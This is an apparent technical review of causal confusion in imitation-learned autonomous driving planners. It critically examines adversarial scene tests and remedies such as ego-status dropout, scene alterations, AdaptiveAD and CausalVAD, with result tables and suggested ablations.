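A crash in an adversarial scene shows that the planner has a weakness. To attribute the crash to causal confusion, a researcher needs to show that a reference driver can handle the scene, that the adversarial change to the scene affected only an irrelevant cue, and that a random change of the same size does less harm.

KING's reference driver is an expert that knows the exact state of every other vehicle, so it may solve scenes that a driver with ordinary sensors couldn't. The attacking cars follow fixed paths once the search ends, so a driver can sometimes avoid them by driving a little slower throughout, without reacting to the danger.

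Most searches alter a road user that the planner should respond to, so a crash may mean only that the planner had too little training on such hazards. Too little training on hazards can't explain a crash when the search can change only something irrelevant, such as the position of a parked car far from the route.

The random change shows whether the planner is simply unstable. Suppose a search moves that parked car by up to a metre within its parking bay, in 200 scenes. These are invented results:

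| Change to the parked car | Crashes, tested planner | Crashes, reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| One random shift | 3 | 0 |
| Worst of 100 random shifts | 6 | 0 |
| Worst shift found by a search of 100 steps | 40 | 0 |

The planner responds to particular positions of the parked car. If a single random shift had caused 35 crashes, the planner would be unstable under almost any small change, and the search would have provided little evidence about a specific cue.

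Even the result in the table doesn't quite establish causal confusion, because neural networks can be sensitive to odd input patterns that have nothing to do with their training data. The researcher should therefore look for what the 40 harmful positions have in common and check whether human drivers in the training data braked or turned more often when a parked car stood in one of them.

The table below compares the studies on the three conditions.

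| Study | Was the crash avoidable? | Was only an irrelevant cue changed? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, the human path stays clear | No | Other search methods |
| Hanselmann and colleagues, *KING* | Mostly, according to a rule-based expert | No | Random search |
| Hanselmann and colleagues, *EMPERROR* | Unknown, given the false detections | No | Most likely detections |
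| Zhan and colleagues, appearance and motion edits | Yes, the human path remains valid | Largely | Unedited generated video |
| Geng and colleagues | Not tested | No | Replayed traffic |
| Seyam and colleagues | Yes, each attack has an escape | No | No random attacks |

None of them meets all three conditions. *EMPERROR* could come close with a few changes. Its search could alter only the detections of objects that can't affect the route, leaving the van and the pedestrian where they are. A rule-based planner could then be tested on the same false detections, and random changes within the same limits would provide the missing comparison.

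## Retraining planners to resist misleading cues

If a planner fails because it learned a misleading cue, retraining it to rely less on that cue should improve its result on the same test. But most retraining methods also add data, network layers or training tasks, any of which can improve driving by itself. To show that the improvement came from relying less on the cue, a study has to compare the retrained planner with one that got the same additions but not the part of the method that targets the cue.

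### Hiding the past in ChauffeurNet

The simplest remedy is to remove the misleading cue from part of the training data. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes a planner that receives top-down images of the road, the other road users and the car's own past positions. Such a planner might learn to stop at a stop sign only when its past positions show the car already slowing down. In closed loop, it would never stop. The researchers therefore erased the past positions from half of the training examples, so that the planner had to learn when to brake from other inputs, such as the sign.

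Dropout erases the planner's past motion from some training examples, but it doesn't prevent the planner from using past motion when it is available. A sufficiently flexible network could learn to copy its past motion when that is present and look for signs when it is missing. Dropout helps only if what the network learns from the examples without past motion carries over to the others.

The experiments can't show whether dropout helped, because all five versions of the planner had it. All five handled stop signs and red lights in 20 simulated scenes of each kind. The researchers also ran the final version with and without stop signs in 20 scenes, and with and without other vehicles in another 20. It behaved correctly every time, which is good evidence that it used the right cues, although 20 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

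The comparison does isolate the effect of a second remedy, synthetic errors. The researchers shifted the car by up to half a metre in each direction midway along a recorded path, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original one. In 20 scenes where the car started off-centre before a bend, the planner never recovered without these examples and recovered in half the scenes with them. It recovered in all 20 only after the researchers also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and gave imitation less influence on training.

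The most basic version drove far worse than the final one, despite having a lower open-loop error. The researchers concluded that rare and highly interactive situations would require more exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning. CaRL's stability under noisy vehicle motion is consistent with that view.

### Ego-status dropout in PlanTF

*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares a planner, PlanTF, with and without dropout. PlanTF turns each reading of the car's state into a separate vector and combines the vectors through attention. During training, dropout randomly removes the vectors for speed, acceleration and steering, but never those for position and heading.

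The table shows closed-loop nuPlan scores out of 100, with replayed traffic. The hard scenes are those where the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored worst.

| What the planner knows about its car | Open loop | Closed loop | Closed loop, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 52.0 |
| Position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 | 68.4 |
| Full current state | 88.6 | 83.2 | 67.6 |
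| Full current state, with dropout | 87.1 | 86.5 | 72.7 |

The planner with past motion has the best open-loop score and by far the worst closed-loop scores, as one would expect if it copies its past motion. Removing all speed information improves the closed-loop scores but makes the planner poor at matching human paths. Dropout keeps most of the open-loop accuracy and gives the best closed-loop scores.

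The paper reports the full-state version without dropout twice, probably from separate training runs. The two sets of closed-loop scores differ by up to 3 points, which gives some indication of how much scores vary by chance. The dropout version scores higher than both sets in all four closed-loop tests, including those with reacting traffic, so its advantage is probably real.

Cheng and colleagues then tested the suspected cue. In a left turn, they changed the steering reading from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, and the planner without dropout steered off the road. The version with dropout was less sensitive. They also calculated how much a small change in each reading would move the end of the planned path, and again found less sensitivity with dropout. These tests bear more directly on the mechanism than the driving scores do, although the steering example comes from a single scene.

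Synthetic errors helped some versions of the planner much more than others. The next table gives closed-loop scores with replayed traffic. Re-centring means recalculating all coordinates relative to the car's shifted position, so the car is always at the origin, as it is when driving.

| Current state given to the planner | No synthetic errors | Errors added | Errors added and re-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
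| Position and heading | 71.9 | 74.3 | 86.0 |
| Plus speed and acceleration | 80.7 | 79.9 | 81.8 |
| Plus steering, with dropout | 77.3 | 77.7 | 86.5 |

Training with re-centred synthetic errors adds 14 points when the planner receives only its position and heading, 9 points with dropout, and only 1 point when it always receives its speed and acceleration. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this last planner's main problem is that it extrapolates from its own motion, which practice at recovering does not fix. Dropout also seems to need that practice to be useful, since without synthetic errors the dropout planner scores below the one that always receives speed and acceleration. However, these two planners also differ in whether they receive the steering angle.

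### Altered scenes in PLUTO

Dropout only addresses cues from the car itself. A planner can also copy nearby cars, for example by slowing down because they do rather than because the light is red. *PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) keeps PlanTF's dropout and adds six ways of altering a training scene.

| Alteration | Is the recorded path still right? |
|---|---|
| Slightly change the car's position, speed, acceleration or steering | Yes |
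| Remove road users that don't interact with the car | Yes |
| Remove everyone ahead of the car | No |
| Insert a vehicle into the car's path | No |
| Remove road users that interact with the car | No |
| Reverse the traffic light when no vehicle is ahead | No |

For each original scene, the training procedure creates one altered scene in which the recorded path is still right and one in which it isn't. The network turns the three scenes into vectors *z*, *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup>, and the training minimises

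$$L_c = -\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\sigma}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\sigma}+e^{\,\text{sim}(z,z^-)/\sigma}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors and σ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose σ is 0.1, and the original scene has a similarity of 0.9 to the harmless alteration and 0.8 to one where the light has changed from red to green. The loss is then 0.31. If the network learns to separate the two lights and the second similarity falls to 0.2, the loss drops to about 0.001.

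The planner also learns to output the recorded path for the harmlessly altered scene. The right path for the other altered scene is unknown, so that scene appears only in the loss above. The network therefore learns that the light matters but has no target path showing how to respond to it. *AlignDrive* (2026) similarly objects that adding and removing road users influences planning only indirectly.

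The rule for choosing which road users to remove could also introduce a training error. PLUTO counts a road user as interacting with the car if that road user's future position overlaps the car's path. If a driver slows down for a pedestrian who then stays on the kerb, the procedure could remove the pedestrian but keep the slowing path as the right answer, which would train the planner to brake for no visible reason.

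*CarPLAN* (2026) credits PLUTO with mitigating causal confusion. PLUTO was also the first learning-based planner to beat PDM-Closed on nuPlan. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the altered scenes, because the complete system also simulates its best candidate paths and uses hand-written rules to help choose among them, much as PDM-Closed does.

Small gains in driving score are weak evidence for any remedy of this kind. *UniPlanner* (2025) adds a module that suppresses some features during training to prevent shortcut learning. On randomly chosen nuPlan scenes, the module alone raised the closed-loop score from 83.1 to 84.2 with replayed traffic and from 81.3 to 81.7 with reacting traffic. PlanTF's two sets of results for an unchanged planner on such scenes differ by 0.1 points with replayed traffic and 2.7 points with reacting traffic. At least the 0.4-point gain with reacting traffic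 could therefore easily be due to chance.

### Separating perception from ego status in AdaptiveAD

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* changes the planner's structure instead of its training data. Its planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. The scene-driven branch follows VAD but receives no ego status when it builds its BEV grid. The ego-driven branch receives ego status and does not detect individual objects or map elements. A fusion module combines information from both branches into one path.

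The researchers repeated the test with false speed readings on nuScenes. The last column gives AdaptiveAD's absolute loss as a share of VAD's.

| Speed reading | VAD, L2 and collisions | AdaptiveAD, L2 and collisions | Share of VAD's L2 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.61 m, 0.28% | 0.47 m, 0.12% | |
| × 0 | 5.54 m, 2.18% | 4.08 m, 1.13% | 73% |
| × 0.5 | 3.05 m, 0.63% | 2.41 m, 0.25% | 80% |
| × 1.5 | 3.22 m, 1.05% | 2.74 m, 0.76% | 87% |
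| 100 m/s | 14.93 m, 6.26% | 5.06 m, 4.86% | 32% |

AdaptiveAD responds less to false speeds, but still strongly. A false speed reading of zero moves its path by at least 3.6 m on average, even though the design keeps ego status out of the scene-driven branch. The fusion module must therefore be weighting the ego-driven branch heavily. AdaptiveAD's loss is about 60% of what Li and colleagues measured for VAD-Base, which extrapolated the false reading almost completely.

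The benefit is smaller in closed-loop testing. When the speed reading is zero, AdaptiveAD's Bench2Drive driving score drops 29.6 points from 49.5, and VAD's drops 29.7 points from 44.4.

The researchers also added AdaptiveAD's components one at a time, but tested these versions only with the true speed.

| Version | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| One branch, with ego status | 0.57 m | 0.22% |
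| Two branches | 0.62 m | 0.15% |
| Plus distillation | 0.58 m | 0.08% |
| Plus scene information at the start of fusion | 0.52 m | 0.12% |
| Plus extra mapping task | 0.47 m | 0.12% |

Distillation trains the scene-driven branch's bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid to resemble the other branch's, which is sharper because it corrects for the car's motion. The mapping task penalises differences between the predicted and true map in the area visible from both the planned and the recorded path.

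Splitting the planner into two branches made the L2 error slightly worse, so the accuracy gain comes from the later additions. The split did reduce the collision rate, but the rate was lowest before the last two additions. To find out what reduces the reliance on speed, the researchers would have to test all five versions with the same false readings.

### How CausalVAD subtracts context

CausalVAD leaves ego status in place and tries to remove driving context from the planner's queries. Tang and colleagues first run a trained VAD once over the whole training set and save its queries. The K-means++ clustering algorithm then groups similar queries and averages each group into a prototype, producing 10 prototypes for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for the motion of other road users.

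Tang and colleagues chose these numbers to match VAD's 10 object categories, 3 map categories and 6 predicted motion paths. They treat each prototype as a typical driving context. But clustering separates queries by whatever differs most among them, and with 10 groups for 10 object categories, the groups could be cars, pedestrians, cones and so on.

One kind of module uses the prototypes to correct the network's classification scores for objects and map elements. For example, pedestrians and pushchairs often appear together, so a network might use a pushchair as evidence of a pedestrian. The module estimates how much of each score comes from such context and subtracts that part.

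The other kind of module corrects the queries themselves before the network predicts motion and plans a path. It compares a query *S* with a set of prototypes *Z* through attention, which gives *C*, the part of the query that the context predicts. A gate *G*, with values between 0 and 1, then sets how much of that part to subtract:

$$C = \text{Attention}(S, Z), \qquad G = \text{sigmoid}\big(\text{MLP}([S, C])\big), \qquad S_{\text{clean}} = S - G \odot C$$

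An MLP is a small neural network. The modules use map prototypes to correct queries for objects and other road users, and prototypes of objects or motion to correct map queries.

In Tang and colleagues' example, a bus cuts in from the next lane. Vehicles in straight lanes nearly always continue straight, so the bus's query may suggest straight motion too strongly. Suppose one entry of the query stood for straight motion, with a value of 0.9, and another for sideways motion, with a value of 0.3. If the context predicts 0.8 and 0, and the gate is 0.75, the corrected values are

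$$0.9 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.3, \qquad 0.3 - 0.75 \times 0 = 0.3$$

The sideways motion now counts as much as the straight motion, so the planner should detect the bus cutting in more easily. Real queries don't have entries with such clear meanings.

Finally, Tang and colleagues insert the modules into VAD-tiny and train the whole network from scratch for 60 epochs (passes through the data), keeping the prototypes fixed.

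The training loss is the same as VAD's, so nothing in it identifies which part of a query is spurious. If a misleading cue helps predict the expert's path, the gate can learn to leave it in. The minus sign doesn't enforce removal either, because standard attention ends by multiplying its result by a learned matrix, and reversing every sign in that matrix turns the subtraction into an addition. The module can therefore learn anything a similar module that adds context could.

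Tang and colleagues keep the prototypes fixed because training might otherwise shrink them to zero and make the subtraction meaningless. But even with fixed prototypes, training can make the subtraction meaningless by closing the gate.

### Does the subtraction follow from the theory?

The supplement tries to derive the subtraction from the backdoor formula. It assumes that the network's internal score for an action is the sum of a causal part, which depends on the scene *S*, and a spurious part, which depends on the context *z*. With a further approximation that moves the average over contexts inside the softmax function (which turns scores into probabilities), the prediction under intervention becomes

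$$P(Y \mid do(S)) \approx \text{softmax}\big(\phi_{\text{causal}}(S) + \mathbb{E}_z[\phi_{\text{spur}}(z)]\big)$$

The supplement then describes what an ordinary network learns from biased data:

$$\phi_{\text{obs}} \approx \phi_{\text{causal}}(S) + \mathbb{E}_z[\phi_{\text{spur}}(z)]$$

This is the same as the expression inside the softmax. If both equations were right, an ordinary network would already make the correct causal prediction, and subtracting the average spurious part would move it away from that prediction. The subtraction therefore doesn't follow from the equations.

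The mistake is probably in the second equation. An ordinary network learns how often each context occurs together with the scene it sees, so the average should depend on *S*:

$$\phi_{\text{obs}} \approx \phi_{\text{causal}}(S) + \mathbb{E}[\phi_{\text{spur}}(z) \mid S]$$

The difference matters in the earlier invented example, where 20% of all scenes, but two thirds of scenes with a braking lead car, are at intersections. Suppose a braking lead car adds 3 to the score for braking and an intersection adds 2.

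| Score for braking | Lead car brakes | Lead car doesn't brake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4.3 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Prediction under intervention | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Context part fully subtracted | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

With the corrected equation, subtracting the context part does recover the lead car's true effect of 3. Every score is 0.4 too low, but the network could learn to add back this constant. CausalVAD's modules also fit the corrected equation better, because they subtract a term that depends on the query, whereas the average in the published derivation is the same for every query.

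Even the corrected derivation works only if the network can separate the spurious part of the observed score from the causal part. Many different splits add up to the same score, and neither the clustering nor the training loss selects the right one. Tang and colleagues accept that their method is an approximation and does not prove that the data are sufficient to determine the causal effect (identifiability). The evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

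### What the clean-data results show

The ablation tests each kind of module on unaltered nuScenes data.

| Version | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-tiny | 0.74 m | 0.44% |
| Correcting classification scores only | 0.63 m | 0.26% |
| Correcting queries only | 0.57 m | 0.19% |
| Both (CausalVAD) | 0.54 m | 0.11% |

Both modules help, and together they reduce the L2 error by 27% and collisions by 75%. Tang and colleagues write that correcting classification scores is particularly effective against collisions, but correcting the queries does better on both measures.

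Something other than removing confounders could explain these improvements. CausalVAD also detects objects better than VAD-tiny (a mean average precision of 30.5 against 27.4) and predicts the motion of other road users with 17% less error. Better perception and prediction would improve the plan whatever caused them. The modules also add 4.7 million parameters, or 4%, and some of the gain could come from the extra layers.

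The choice of prototypes also makes little difference. With roughly half as many (5, 2 and 3), the L2 error is 0.58 m and the collision rate is 0.15%, so most of the improvement remains. Roughly doubling the original number gives 0.56 m and 0.13%, and two other clustering algorithms give almost the same results as K-means++. Tang and colleagues see this as a sign that the method is robust, but it would also be expected if the content of the prototypes hardly mattered.

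In a plot of the planner's ego queries, offered as further evidence, queries for driving straight, turning left and turning right form clearer groups in CausalVAD than in VAD-tiny. This may show only that CausalVAD represents the navigation command more distinctly.

Adding the modules to SparseDrive reduced its L2 error from 0.58 to 0.53 m and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.06%. In a second version of SparseDrive, the error fell from 0.62 to 0.55 m, so the method isn't limited to VAD. But *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* reports the same fall in L2 error, from 0.58 to 0.53 m, after adding only its extra mapping task to SparseDrive. That task doesn't estimate or subtract any context, so an improvement of this size isn't specific evidence that the modules remove confounders.

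The table gives the clean results on Bench2Drive.

| Planner | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-tiny | 42.73 | 14.18% |
| UniAD | 45.81 | 16.36% |
| CausalVAD | 49.83 | 19.42% |
| DriveMoE | 74.22 | 48.64% |

CausalVAD succeeds on one route in five, and DriveMoE succeeds two and a half times as often. Tang and colleagues point out that DriveMoE was designed for closed-loop driving, whereas CausalVAD was trained only on nuScenes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about causal training itself, but it does show that good open-loop results on nuScenes don't carry over to competent driving in CARLA. CausalVAD's lead of 5.2 percentage points over VAD-tiny is also uncertain, because it would be only about one and a half standard errors even if both planners drove all 220 routes.

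### The missing comparison with dropout

With the reservations already described, CausalVAD does better than VAD-tiny in turns and when given false speeds or noisy queries. Tang and colleagues attribute this to causal intervention. They argue that dropout could not do as well because it suppresses useful and misleading information with equal probability, while their modules remove only the misleading part.

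They argue this but don't test it against a dropout baseline in any of their published experiments. The argument also doesn't fit PlanTF very well. PlanTF applies dropout to speed, acceleration and steering but always keeps position and heading. The dropout operates only during training, so the planner can still use its true speed on the road.

Targeting may well matter. *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019) used a driving simulator to compare uniform dropout with dropout guided by human gaze. The gaze-guided version successfully overtook other cars 31.5% more often and drove about 55% further before its first infraction. But this result supports better-targeted dropout as much as it supports CausalVAD.

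The similar results of CausalVAD and AdaptiveAD may be another reason for doubt. Under the four false speeds, CausalVAD's L2 loss is 69%, 75%, 81% and 31% of its baseline's, close to AdaptiveAD's 73%, 80%, 87% and 32%, even though one method keeps speed out of a BEV grid and the other subtracts context from queries. The similarity may be a coincidence, especially since the baselines differ. But both planners could also be benefiting from something they share, such as extra layers or better perception, rather than from their different methods.

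The following versions of VAD-tiny would help to separate these explanations.

| Version to train | If it does as well as CausalVAD |
|---|---|
| Same number of added parameters, no prototypes | The extra layers explain the gain |
| CausalVAD's modules with random prototypes | The stored contexts don't matter |
| Ego-status dropout wherever speed enters the network | A simpler remedy is enough against false speeds |
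| Dropout of whole object or map queries | Subtracting context has no special advantage |

The random prototypes should have the same size and spread as the real ones, because attention depends on both. Each version would need several training runs with different random seeds, since PlanTF's scores varied by up to 3 points without any change in design.

The tests should then apply the same perturbations to every version, including a false speed reading with and without a van cutting in. Suppose that, under the false reading, the van shortens CausalVAD's three-second path by 15 m but shortens the paths of the versions with random prototypes or dropout by only 5 m. That would be good evidence that the stored contexts help the planner respond to traffic. If the van shortened all the paths by about 15 m, dropout would be the better choice, because it needs no prototype dictionary or extra computation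 while driving.
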